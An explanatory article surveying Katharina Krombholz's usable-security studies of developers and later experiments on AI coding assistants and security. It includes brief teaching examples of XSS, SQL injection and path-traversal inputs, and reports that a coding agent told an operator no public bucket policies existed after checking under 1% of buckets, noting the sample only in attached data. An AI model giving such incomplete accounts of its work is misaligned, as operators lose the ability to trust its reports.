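# Katharina Krombholz's developer security research and AI coding assistants

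## Who Katharina Krombholz is and how she studies developers

Katharina Krombholz is a computer scientist who works on usable security, the study of how people use security technology and how its design helps or hinders them. She is tenured faculty at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, where she heads the Usable Security group. She earned a master's degree in media informatics at TU Wien in 2012 and completed her doctorate in 2016. Before joining CISPA, she was a senior researcher at SBA Research, an Austrian information security centre.

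Much of the early work in her field dealt with ordinary computer users, such as people who click through browser warnings. Her group studies both these users and what CISPA calls "knowledgeable experts like administrators and developers". The premise is that experts are users too. Someone who sets up a web server has limited time and works with an interface that somebody else designed. If many competent people make the same mistake with it, the design is a more likely cause than carelessness. These mistakes are either vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit, or misconfigurations, which are settings that leave a system exposed even if its code is sound.

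Developers now do much of this work with AI coding assistants, which use large language models to suggest, write or explain code, either in a chat or in the code editor. Some are coding agents, which carry out a task in many steps, editing files and running commands themselves. Security depends heavily on whether developers have calibrated trust in these tools, meaning trust that matches how often a tool is right, so that they check its work when needed.

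Krombholz's contribution to that question is indirect. None of the titles in her CISPA publication list, *Veröffentlichungen von Katharina Krombholz*, as stored on 30 November 2026, concerns developers using AI coding assistants. One entry, for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, has no title there. Based on author lists on the aggregator rankdblp, the only candidate is *From Discovery to Decisions* (2026), a paper on mobile app users and privacy that she wrote with Riyadh, Bugiel and three others. Her closest work is a 2026 study of cloud misconfigurations that discusses language models as a source of help. Her dblp bibliography, *Katharina Krombholz*, also lists several papers on a different subject, how industry practitioners think about attacks on machine learning systems. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, an interview study about the assistants by Klemmer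 and colleagues (2024), also came out of CISPA, but she was not involved.

Her own experiments show in detail how developers and administrators used earlier kinds of help: tutorials, official documentation, automated tools and, in one case, an early version of GitHub Copilot.

### Setting up HTTPS by hand

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. A second protocol, TLS, provides the encryption, and a website's operator has to switch it on. To do this by hand, the operator generates a pair of cryptographic keys, puts the public one into a "certificate signing request" with the site's domain name, and sends the request to a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to confirm who controls which domain. The authority sends back a certificate, which the operator installs in the server's configuration files. The site then works over HTTPS,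 but its security may still be weak. To harden it, the operator switches off old protocol versions, chooses strong cipher suites (combinations of encryption algorithms) and turns on HSTS, a setting that makes browsers use only encrypted connections to the site.

Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, watched 28 students configure TLS on an Apache web server in December 2015. To select participants, the team wrote a quiz based on 15 job advertisements for system administrators and invited the best scorers among students who had passed several security courses. Seventeen of the 28 had configured TLS before. Each participant played the administrator of a smaller company about to undergo a security audit, and had two hours and free use of the internet to make the configuration as secure as possible. Participants thought aloud while an observer took notes,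 and the team kept their browser and command histories. The team then graded the finished servers by the criteria of the Qualys SSL Test, a widely used rating scheme.

Four people had no valid configuration when time ran out. Of the other 24, six got a grade in the A range, sixteen a B and two a C. All 17 participants who had configured TLS before produced a working server, but only five of them reached the A range. Experience seems to have helped people avoid outright failure much more than it helped them get a strong result, though with 28 participants the statistical evidence for a link between experience and grade is weak (p = 0.046).

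Nineteen participants had to write their signing request more than once, and fourteen filled in the domain name field incorrectly. Six made a self-signed certificate, which no authority has confirmed, and tried to upload it to the authority instead of a request. One of those six had recently set up TLS on Apache. All but six participants found Apache's configuration file structure confusing. Only five installed the complete chain of certificates that links a site's certificate to the authority. Without the chain, a site can get at most a B under the rating scheme.

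Participants tried to fill the gaps in their knowledge by searching the web, and this behavior matters most for a comparison with AI coding assistants. They visited an average of 60 websites in the two hours, with a range of 20 to 147. The team found no link between the number of sites and the grade. Many participants began following one tutorial, discovered that it did not fit their server and switched to another. Everyone who got as far as choosing cipher suites took the choice from search results or online recommendations "without questioning", as Krombholz and colleagues put it. They lacked the up-to-date understanding of the algorithms needed to choose for themselves, so the security of the server depended on the quality of the page they found. One participant, whose remark gave the paper its title, admitted not knowing whether the online source was trustworthy.

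The team also interviewed seven professional security auditors, who saw the same weaknesses in companies. They reported weak default settings and administrators without the time to learn the fundamentals. Several administrators had defended weak settings as necessary for older browsers. The auditors often considered this an excuse, particularly on internal systems, where the company knows every device that connects. All seven wanted servers to be secure by default, so that an administrator would have to act to weaken them. One pointed to Caddy, a web server that obtains its own certificates and comes with sensible TLS settings. Krombholz and colleagues also concluded that setting up HTTPS and securing it should be one process, and that the administrator can relax the settings afterwards if necessary.

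Krombholz and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on real-world security because the participants were students in a laboratory who knew that security was the point, and the experiment ended before the long-term work of renewing certificates and reacting to new attacks. The paper got some attention outside academia, including a long article in the German computer magazine *c't* and a mention in the Bulletproof TLS Newsletter, according to SBA Research's *SBA at USENIX Security & Usenix Magazine*. In 2022, Krombholz co-authored another paper on whether HTTPS configurations were still a challenge.

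### What Certbot took over

The market for certificates was changing while the students worked on their servers. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that began operating in 2015, issues certificates for free. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, offers Certbot, a companion tool that automatically requests a certificate and installs it on the server.

*A Usability Evaluation of Let’s Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019), which Krombholz co-authored, tested whether this helps. The team adapted the 2017 experiment and had 31 computer science students set up HTTPS twice, once with Certbot and once through a traditional certificate authority, in random order. Comparing each student's two attempts controlled for the large differences in skill between people. Students had up to three hours for the traditional route and two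 for Certbot. This time the team did not select for skill, because it also wanted to see how Certbot affected weaker participants' results. It told all the students which security requirements to meet and how to test for them, since earlier research had found that computer science students tend to leave security out unless asked to include it.

Certbot improved both usability and security, and Tiefenau and colleagues found its usability improvements particularly important for the less skilled participants. That fits the pattern of errors from 2017, when the wrongly completed requests and the self-signed certificates all arose in dealing with the certificate authority. Certbot handles that step itself, without the user ever seeing a signing request or learning what one is.

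The 2017 and 2019 studies are hard to compare directly as before and after. The 2019 students had explicit goals and a test to check their work against, which the 2017 students lacked, and they could ask for help through a support channel. The evidence for automation therefore comes from the comparison within the 2019 study. A smaller experiment by another group at about the same time had less clear results. According to Tiefenau and colleagues, none of its nine participants finished the traditional route and four finished with Let's Encrypt, but in a second round with more skilled participants, three out of five succeeded either way. Automation also left some things undone. In 2017 Krombholz and colleagues noted that the Let's Encrypt plug-ins for Apache could set protocol versions and cipher suites but left out HSTS. Another group measured domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate and found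 that only half answered with a valid one on the standard HTTPS port.

In one respect, AI coding assistants are more like the tutorials of 2017 than like Certbot. They produce a new answer for each request, and the user still has to judge whether it is a good one. Certbot follows a procedure that its developers worked out in advance, so the user can rely on it without understanding cipher suites.

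### Defending web pages against injected code

The two later studies moved from servers to the code of web pages, and to an attack for which no tool like Certbot exists. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker makes a web page run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. That code can do whatever the page's own code can do, such as steal a login session. On the server side, the flaw lies in the program that assembles the page before sending it out, and popular frameworks now guard against it automatically. Client-side XSS arises later, in the JavaScript that runs in the browser. A made-up example takes two lines:

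```js
const name = new URLSearchParams(location.search).get("name");
document.getElementById("greeting").innerHTML = "Hello " + name;
```

The page reads a name from its web address and displays it. If an attacker sends someone a link in which the "name" is `<img src=foo onerror=alert(1)>`, the browser tries to load an image that does not exist and then runs the code after `onerror`. Here that code only opens a harmless message box, but the attacker could write something else.

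One defence against XSS is Content Security Policy (CSP), a list that a website sends to the browser to say where scripts may come from. By default it also blocks scripts written directly into the page and `eval`, a function that runs text as code. CSP can in principle stop most XSS, but most published policies are easy to get around, and Krombholz joined a team that studied why. For *12 Angry Developers* (2021), Roth, Gröber, Backes, Krombholz and Stock held remote coding interviews with twelve developers, who tried to write a policy for a small web application while explaining their decisions. According to the follow-up study by Roth, Gröber and colleagues, *Trust Me If You Can* (2024), the twelve developers had trouble understanding which attacks the policy covers and did not know the difference between client-side and server-side XSS. Scripts from other companies were another obstacle,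 because a site that embeds maps or advertisements often has to allow `eval` for them, and CSP then allows it for every script on the page. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the team later described the application as "rather artificial", with features included on purpose to make writing a policy difficult.

The 2024 study therefore used real embedded services, including Google Analytics and the Twitter and Facebook widgets. It examined Trusted Types, an addition to CSP that Google engineers proposed in 2017. When Trusted Types is on, the browser refuses to pass ordinary text to risky functions such as `innerHTML` or `eval`. The developer has to supply a sanitizer, a function that first removes anything dangerous from the text. Google reported in 2021 that it had deployed Trusted Types on 130 of its services and had seen no client-side XSS in the protected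 applications. Some browser makers replied that writing sanitizers would be too hard for most developers, but neither side had tested this on ordinary developers.

A plausible first attempt at a sanitizer looks like this:

```js
trustedTypes.createPolicy("default", {
  createHTML: text => text.replaceAll("<script", "")
});
```

A filter that strips out script tags doesn't stop the attack above, because the malicious link contains no script tag. Two participants ended up with such a filter. A stricter version that turns every `<` into harmless text stops the attack, but it also breaks the Twitter and Facebook widgets, which need to insert real HTML. For HTML, developers can use DOMPurify, an established library that removes dangerous parts and keeps the rest. But Trusted Types also requires two other sanitizers, one for script code and one for the addresses of scripts. No comparable library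 exists for script code, and it is hard to imagine one, because the attacker's program and the advertiser's program are both valid JavaScript and no forbidden character distinguishes them.

Thirteen web developers tried the task between July 2022 and April 2023, in interviews that lasted about 80 minutes on average. The team had already simplified the task after two trial participants came nowhere close to a solution, and kept simplifying it as the interviews went on. Seven participants produced a secure HTML sanitizer, but every HTML sanitizer that participants wrote themselves was trivial to bypass. Eleven could explain server-side XSS, but only eight could also explain client-side XSS. Those who could not tell the two apart all failed to create a proper sanitizer. Nobody found a secure solution for script code. Some proposed recognising permitted code by its pattern or structure, which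 an attacker can imitate. The team's own sample solution checks which function is asking to run the code, and it is only as safe as the third party's scripts.

After the coding task, ten of the thirteen participants had a lower opinion of Trusted Types than before. The ten who filled in a standard usability questionnaire gave Trusted Types an average score of 58.75 out of 100, which counts as marginally acceptable. The group had more security training than usual, with seven participants having a background in it, so Roth and colleagues regard the problems they saw as a minimum. However, the 90-minute limit and the presence of an observer may have added to those problems.

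Trusted Types itself caused part of the difficulty. When the Twitter widget created an embedded frame inside the page, the frame inherited the rule that all text needs a sanitizer, but not the sanitizers themselves. This produced a string of errors that no participant had caused. Roth and colleagues asked browser makers to pass the sanitizers on automatically and to let HTML sanitizers keep scripts that a page needs. They also published a step-by-step guide for developers. At the time of the interviews, only browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, supported Trusted Types. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had formally objected in June 2021 and withdrew its opposition in December 2023, which cleared the way for a standard. The paper appeared in August 2024, so its publication cannot have prompted that decision.

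### Copied code and one use of Copilot

The interviewers in the Trusted Types study told participants to use any resource they liked, so the study shows how developers handle borrowed code. Most of those who wrote their own HTML sanitizer began by pasting in an online guide's strict example, which disables every tag. When the widgets stopped working, some participants loosened the sanitizer until they worked again, which also made the attack possible again. The guide's example was secure but did not suit a page with third-party content, and the people adapting it did not know which part of it provided the protection.

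Official advice also caused trouble. One guide told developers to use the "default" policy sparingly and to prefer policies that their code calls by name. This advice cannot work for a page that embeds third-party scripts, because those scripts don't call the developer's named policies. Four participants followed it and had to start again. Borrowing worked better when the source was reliable and its solution suited the task. One developer chose DOMPurify only because OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, recommends it, and it was the correct choice for HTML.

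One of the thirteen, a trainee software developer identified as Participant 12, used the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, typing a comment into the editor that asked for Trusted Types based on DOMPurify. Copilot suggested code for all three sanitizers. The HTML sanitizer was essentially correct but lacked the library's import. Copilot also used DOMPurify for script code and script addresses, although the library is not built for either. Those two sanitizers were easy to bypass, and the advertisement on the page stopped working. In the output Roth and colleagues print, the name of the library's main function is misspelled in all three places, which would have stopped the code from running. They do not comment on this, and it may be a transcription error.

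Other participants made the same mistake without an assistant. Of the seven who used a sanitizing library, six applied it to script code and addresses too, and only three of them later noticed that this could not work. Copilot's suggestion was therefore no worse than what most of the others came up with. Participant 12 had also named DOMPurify in the request, so part of the misconception may have existed before Copilot suggested any code. This one case isn't enough to determine whether the assistant helped or harmed. That would require far more people using it and a control group doing the same task without it. Copilot was also still a very early tool, as the last interview took place in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

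## Cloud misconfigurations and language models as a source of help

Krombholz's laboratory studies show how people go wrong on tasks researchers set, but reveal less about mistakes at work, where operators must also deal with managers, deadlines and old systems. In *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) asked operators what they thought caused such mistakes. One of their motivating cases was the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed data on 143 million people. A patch for the flaw had been available for months, and Equifax blamed a single employee for not installing it.

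The team first interviewed six operators over IRC, a text chat system, after recruiting them in the channel of a German network operators' group. It used their answers to create an online questionnaire, which 221 current and former operators completed in the summer of 2017. Of these, 77% acknowledged misconfiguring something that mattered for security. The share rose to 89% once they saw a list of specific examples. Almost a third said that at least one of their misconfigurations had led to a security incident.

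Respondents could name more than one cause for the misconfigurations they had come across. The most common were lack of knowledge (79%), one person being solely responsible for a system (77%), lack of experience (76%) and insufficient quality assurance (73%). The use of default settings was the most common cause in the systems themselves, which fits the HTTPS auditors' wish for servers that are secure by default. Fewer blamed unqualified leadership (39%) or financial decisions (31%), although the interviewees had complained about both at length.

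One interviewee also mentioned online tutorials with the bad advice to run `chmod -Rv 0777 ./`, a command that lets every user of a machine read, change and run all the files in a folder. He said experienced operators would never do this, but "it's written on the Internet."

Operators also tended to distrust their tools. Their average agreement that they trusted all their tools and equipment was −0.65 on a scale from −2 to +2. People with less than a year in the job averaged +0.40, and those with more than 20 years averaged −1.03. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that tools that don't work as promised wear people down, and they worry that distrustful operators will also avoid tools that would protect them. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's trust fell. It also relied on volunteers, most of them in Europe, and on their own accounts of their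 mistakes.

The team recommended automation, up-to-date documentation, shared responsibility and blameless reviews after incidents. An AI coding assistant could supply some of the missing knowledge, but it would help less when an operator works alone and has nobody to check the result.

### What cloud operators ask about

*Mapping the Cloud* (2026), by Hashmi, Kashif and colleagues, including Krombholz, uses Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, instead of a survey to study the problems cloud operators have. A cloud operator here is anyone who sets up or runs cloud services, whether a developer, administrator or network engineer.

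The team started from about 930,000 posts whose tags contained the name of a hosting provider or the word "cloud". To find those about security or privacy, it had GPT-4 draft 450 keywords. Two researchers then checked 25 posts for each keyword, and the team dropped 17 keywords that mostly brought up irrelevant posts, such as "updates", which usually referred to changing data in a database. The team searched with the remaining keywords and added 85 posts that an older search method had found, for a total of 251,904 posts from August 2008 to March 2024.

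A topic model then sorted the posts. This is a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur together, without anyone defining the topics in advance. It produced 70 topics. Two researchers read five posts from each topic, then five more at a time until further posts raised no new security or privacy issues. They read 625 posts in all and found five kinds of challenge:

- authentication and access control, which means establishing who a person or program is and what they may do
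- secure communication and encryption, including the HTTPS certificates that troubled the students in 2017
- network configuration, such as firewalls and routes between private networks
- logging and monitoring
- data backups and recovery

Authentication and access control was the most common problem, and it appeared in all seven cloud uses the team identified, from building web applications to automating their release. A cloud application consists of many separate services, and each has to prove its identity to the next and hold the right permissions. A question about a database or a failed release can therefore turn out to be about permissions. The team's estimates of how common each problem is are only upper limits, because they counted every post in any topic where a sampled post showed the problem. However, a new random sample of 200 posts showed a similar distribution.

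One case concerned S3, Amazon's file storage service. An operator had copied an example permission policy from the provider and still couldn't open a storage bucket, which is roughly an online folder. A made-up rule of the same kind looks like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*"
}
```

Whoever holds this rule may read the files in the bucket "invoices". The rule is correct, but it only works if the operator attaches it to the right role, the identity under which a program runs. If the operator attaches it to the role that installs an application, but the application runs under a different role, Amazon denies the application access. In the real case, the accepted answer was to leave the policy unchanged and attach it to the right role. Hashmi and colleagues suggest templates that distinguish between such roles, decision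 trees for attaching permissions, and checks that warn of a likely mismatch.

This operator's mistake locked people out. Fixing the error by adding `"Principal": "*"` to a policy on the bucket itself would be more dangerous, because it opens the files to everyone on the internet unless another setting blocks public access. The application then works, so its operator has no reason to ask a question. Stack Overflow therefore probably contains many more mistakes that stop something from working than mistakes that expose data without causing an error.

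About 38% of the posts had an accepted answer, which the person asking had marked as the most helpful. In the sample, these answers changed the code and explained its settings, suggested a different cloud service or function, or pointed to documentation. Nearly half of all accepted answers linked to an outside source, often the same official documentation that people cited in their questions. Many of these people had read the documentation but could not apply it to their own system. The team did not grade the accepted answers for security, so acceptance shows only that an answer satisfied the person who asked.

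The team split the data at 25 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, to see whether language models had changed the challenges people posted about. It found no new themes in 100 posts from the later period and concluded that the main challenges had stayed the same. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because anyone who got a good answer from a chatbot had no need to post. The number of posts fell in 2023 and 2024, which the team attributes partly to chatbots. The team excluded accepted answers from the later period because language models might have written some of them.

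### The case for a model that knows the setup

Hashmi and colleagues consider language models a promising source of help with cloud configuration but doubt the accuracy of the models' answers. They cite a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people found human answers on Stack Overflow more correct, concise and useful than ChatGPT's. Hashmi's team did not test any AI coding assistants. They cover language models only briefly in their discussion and don't include them in the future work listed at the end of their conference slides.

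The researchers suspect that missing context is part of the problem. In one post, somebody asked how to automate backups of Amazon servers but said little about the servers or the kind of backup they needed. A language model given the same question would have to guess the missing details or request them. The researchers therefore propose fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose, that work inside an operator's cloud configuration and are "fully aware of the capabilities and limitations of operators' setups". They don't explain how a model would get this information. Fine-tuning alone seems a poor way to provide it, since cloud settings can change the day after the training ends. Giving a model access to the current settings is more practical, and coding agents can already work that way.

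The other worry is that language models, whose training data includes Stack Overflow posts, could learn from faulty answers and repeat them to far more people than read the original posts. Hashmi and colleagues call for accurate training data to prevent this, but they did not measure how many answers were faulty or whether any model had learned from them.

The paper appeared at NDSS, an academic security conference, in February 2026. Hashmi, its first author, also summarised it for the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, in *Mapping Community Responses to Cloud Security Misconfigurations*. The summary repeats the proposal, but it is not an independent assessment.

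### Configuration scripts written by language models

Other researchers have tested how well language models configure systems when given little information about the setup. Many operators now use infrastructure as code, which means they describe servers, storage and permissions in a text file and a tool such as Terraform builds them. A mistake in the file becomes a misconfiguration when the tool runs.

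In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) gave 89 tasks to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found only 7% of the resulting scripts secure. Adding the word "secure" to the request raised the share to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. These figures do not describe ordinary use, because the team built every task around an insecure pattern from a real script. Some tasks, for example, asked for passwords to be protected with SHA1, an outdated algorithm, so a model could pass only by departing from the request. The criteria for insecurity also included comments that hint at unfinished work. The lack of warnings is more worrying. Three quarters of GPT-4o's scripts were insecure and came without a warning, and the share was still 44% when the request asked for secure code.

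Both of those models were old by the time the study appeared. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write Terraform scripts for Amazon storage, encryption keys and private networks. They checked the scripts with two automated scanners, Trivy and the stricter Checkov. Each of these three models wrote more than a hundred scripts from prompts that didn't mention security. None of those scripts passed Checkov, and at most five per model passed Trivy. Adding general advice to the prompts, such as to encrypt data and block public access, raised Claude's Trivy passes from 4 to 102. With the most detailed prompts, which listed the scanners' rules and the settings they require, 92.5% of Claude's scripts passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. Gemini reached 79.2% on Trivy, but GPT-5.4 reached only 16.4%,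 lower than with general advice.

The models could evidently write much safer scripts than they did without security instructions. But someone who can list the required settings already has most of the knowledge that operators in the 2018 survey said was lacking. General advice is easier to give, and a company could add it to every prompt automatically.

These pass rates don't show whether people would do better. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 files written by models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had about 3.5 times as many warnings per resource (a server, bucket or other component). The gap was widest for files with a single resource and was not statistically significant for those with 20 or more. Shaw points out that people are also least likely to review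 short files carefully.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the figure of 3.5. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port. Without them, every model still did worse than the human baseline, but only 15 prompts left security entirely unspecified, too few to measure what the models do by default. The human files came from public collections of production-style and reference infrastructure, which may be tidier than an average company's files. Shaw also notes that his software undercounted resources in two of the four file formats, which inflates the number of warnings per resource in those formats. In Terraform, where the count is most reliable, the models averaged 4.60 warnings per resource and people 2.75, although this comparison doesn't adjust for file size.

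Models from different companies all scored between 3.2 and 3.9 times the human rate. Shaw takes this narrow range as a sign of a shared cause, plausibly the public code in their training data, where permissive settings are common. Shaw didn't examine any training data, but the explanation is close to Hashmi and colleagues' worry about forum answers. Firouzi and colleagues compared two models' answers to Stack Overflow questions with the accepted answers. The models' answers resembled each other (73% on an automated measure of text similarity) much more than they resembled the accepted answers (41%). This makes word-for-word copying an unlikely explanation in general, though a model could still have learned a bad practice from many examples without reproducing any of them.

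Scanner warnings can overstate or understate risk. Some concern missing logs and would never lead to a breach. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of building software by prompting AI, reports that when models fix the problems a scanner flags, they can open new ways to gain extra privileges that the scanner's rules don't cover. All these tests also used models older than the leading ones of late 2026.

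### Agents with access to a live account

In Shaw's test, each model got one request and no information about an existing system. The proposal from Hashmi and colleagues is for the opposite situation. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), the closest test of that proposal, gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, read-only access to a live Amazon account and asked them 28 security questions about it. The test was meant to compare the agents with a commercial product, the Sola Security Brain, and the questions may suit that product. Many required a complete search of the account, and the agents had a limited number of steps. Explaining why one application can't open one bucket, as in the Stack Overflow case, would require much less searching.

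In one task, Claude Code reported that the account had no bucket policies, but 65 buckets had a policy that let anyone read from them, the same kind of setting as the `"Principal": "*"` above. The agent had checked 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets. It disclosed the sample size only in data attached to the answer, so an operator who read the answer alone would not have known that it had skipped more than 99% of the buckets.

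## Experiments on whether AI assistants make code less secure

Models working alone produced the configuration scripts and account searches above. Three early experiments instead compared people coding with and without an AI assistant, and their results seemed to disagree. Much better assistants have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But researchers still cite them, and the reasons for the disagreement also apply to newer studies.

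### Five security tasks with OpenAI's Codex

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave five short programming tasks to 47 people, about two thirds of them undergraduates and 15% professionals. At random, 33 got an assistant and 14 did not. The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code (OpenAI's current coding agent has the same name). Participants typed requests into a separate window and copied over whatever they wanted to use. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. Two researchers then graded each answer for security. These are the shares of participants whose answers were fully secure:

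| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The control group did better on four of the five tasks, though at most half of its answers to any task were fully secure. On the encryption task, about half of the participants with the assistant gave an insecure answer, compared with 14% of the control group. Some used a substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another. For signing, Codex often used libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. One participant added a missing import and submitted the code after it passed tests they had written, but the tests only checked that the code worked. On the folder task, Codex often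 wrote code that checked only whether a file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes that check but leads outside the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level".

The C task had mixed results, partly because some participants solved an easier version, for instance by leaving out the commas. The team dropped a sixth task, displaying a user's text in a browser, because its wording was too vague. That task was the closest to Krombholz's work on XSS, and none of the participants who used the assistant to insert the text into a page sanitised it.

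The database task shows how little can separate a secure answer from an insecure one. Participants had to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a table. Here is a made-up insecure line, followed by a secure one:

```js
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");

db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

Codex often wrote insecure code like the first line, which pastes the name straight into the database command. If someone enters `Ann', 20), ('Bob` as a name, the quotation ends early and the database adds two students instead of one. This is SQL injection, and an attacker could use it to get at other data. The second line is a prepared statement, which keeps the command and the values apart, so the database stores the whole string as a single name. Both lines work for a student called Ann, so a simple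 test would not reveal the difference.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests, and the control group of 14 is too small to support firm conclusions. According to the paper's text, 36% of participants with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group (p = 0.041). But the results table gives 21% for the control group, which is three people instead of one, and the same test then gives a p-value of about 0.3. When the team controlled for experience and corrected for testing several tasks, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task, and its effect across all five just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

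On every task, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. On the folder task, participants with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure ones, with averages of 4.0 and 1.5, although only four people with the assistant gave a secure answer.

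Participants who described the task clearly, supplied a function's name and inputs, or asked for small helper functions tended to get more secure code. A third of all prompts closely repeated Codex's previous output, and this approach seldom led to a secure answer. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security. Participants could adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model varies its answers. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave an insecure answer, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that people comfortable with such settings may simply be better programmers.

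In January 2023, Stanford University announced the finding under a blunter headline, which was about AI making code buggier and did not mention security.

### Two experiments in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found no such harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write parts of a shopping-list program in C, where programmers manage memory themselves and small mistakes can become vulnerabilities. Half the students had an assistant that suggested code as they typed, much like Copilot, and ran on a less powerful version of Codex. Three researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading the submissions and counted the flaws per line of code, with a separate count for severe flaws based on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Many severe flaws came from using `sprintf`, which writes text into a fixed stretch of memory without checking that it fits, instead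 of the safer `snprintf`, which stops at a maximum length.

The assisted group averaged fewer severe flaws per line, up to 22% fewer depending on which functions the team included. The team formally tested only whether the assisted group's rate was at most 10% higher than the control group's. The result was significant for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed significance for those that also passed the functional tests (p = 0.06). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that the assistant caused 10% more security bugs, but 10% was the largest increase the team was prepared to tolerate, not a measured increase.

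The result also depends on whether one counts flaws per function or in total. Students with the assistant wrote more functions that compiled (204, compared with 139) and more code overall. Their code had 2.21 severe flaws per function, slightly more than the control group's 2.09, but 451 in total, compared with 290. A company that uses an assistant to produce more software may care most about the total. In the assisted group, students wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the assistant's code was about as flawed as their own. The main weakness of the study is its participants. Some had never programmed in C, and 47 of the 105 people who signed up did not complete any code for the team to analyse.

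In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024) tested 25 people, mostly graduate students new to Copilot. Each participant wrote a sign-in function and a function that carries out a list of transactions, both in C, using Copilot for only one of them. The team checked for 11 kinds of vulnerability in the first function and 12 in the second, and scored each working solution from 0 to 100, where 100 meant it had none of these vulnerabilities.

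The median score for the sign-in function was 82 with or without Copilot. For the transaction problem it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but neither problem showed a statistically significant difference. Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot may help with harder problems, because people who are struggling to get their code to work stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay the same. However, they had not planned to compare an easy problem with a hard one, and the transaction problem had only 18 valid solutions, so the difference could well be due to chance.

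Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement among the three studies. Four of Perry and colleagues' five tasks were in Python or JavaScript, and most turned on one or two security decisions, such as which cipher to use. If Codex got one wrong, the whole answer could count as insecure. In the other two studies, participants wrote longer programs with many possible flaws, so one bad suggestion had less effect on the score. The three studies agree about C, since Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task.

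All three studies recruited mostly students, so differences between participants explain less of the difference in results. Perry and colleagues got a worse result than Sandoval and colleagues despite using a stronger version of Codex, so a weaker model doesn't explain it. How people used the assistant may matter more, since asking for a whole answer in a separate window is different from accepting short suggestions while typing. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

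### Freelancers with and without Gemini

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, mostly with working developers. They hired freelancers on Upwork to write part of a Python web application in which users register, log in and keep a list of links. Of the 159 people in the final sample, a third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each of the 138 working solutions one point for each of five common vulnerabilities it avoided.

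The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, though the one between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065). The team had calculated that it needed 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but it scored only working code, which excluded 21 of them. The study therefore found no sign that Gemini made code less secure, and Gemini may have helped a little.

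AI helped, if at all, mainly with well-known problems. Without AI, 40% of solutions stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% for free Gemini and 20% for paid. The shares vulnerable to SQL injection were 21%, 7% and 14%, respectively. But over 90% of solutions in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it. Most solutions in every group were also vulnerable to XSS, including 66% of those written with paid Gemini.

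More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. About five more years of experience was associated with 23% higher odds of avoiding each vulnerability, according to the regression table, although one sentence in the paper gives the figure as 43%. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot replace programming experience. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their analysis, which did not test whether experience mattered less for people who had Gemini.

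Security experience had no significant effect on the scores. Among users of paid Gemini, people with security experience did worse on average than those without it, scoring 2.00 compared with 2.68. In the group without AI, the two averages were almost identical. The researchers suggest that people with a security background may have been overconfident, or that the others relied more on Gemini or asked it more about security. They had no record of the prompts, so they could not check these explanations. The security experience category was also broad, as it included anyone who had taken a security course.

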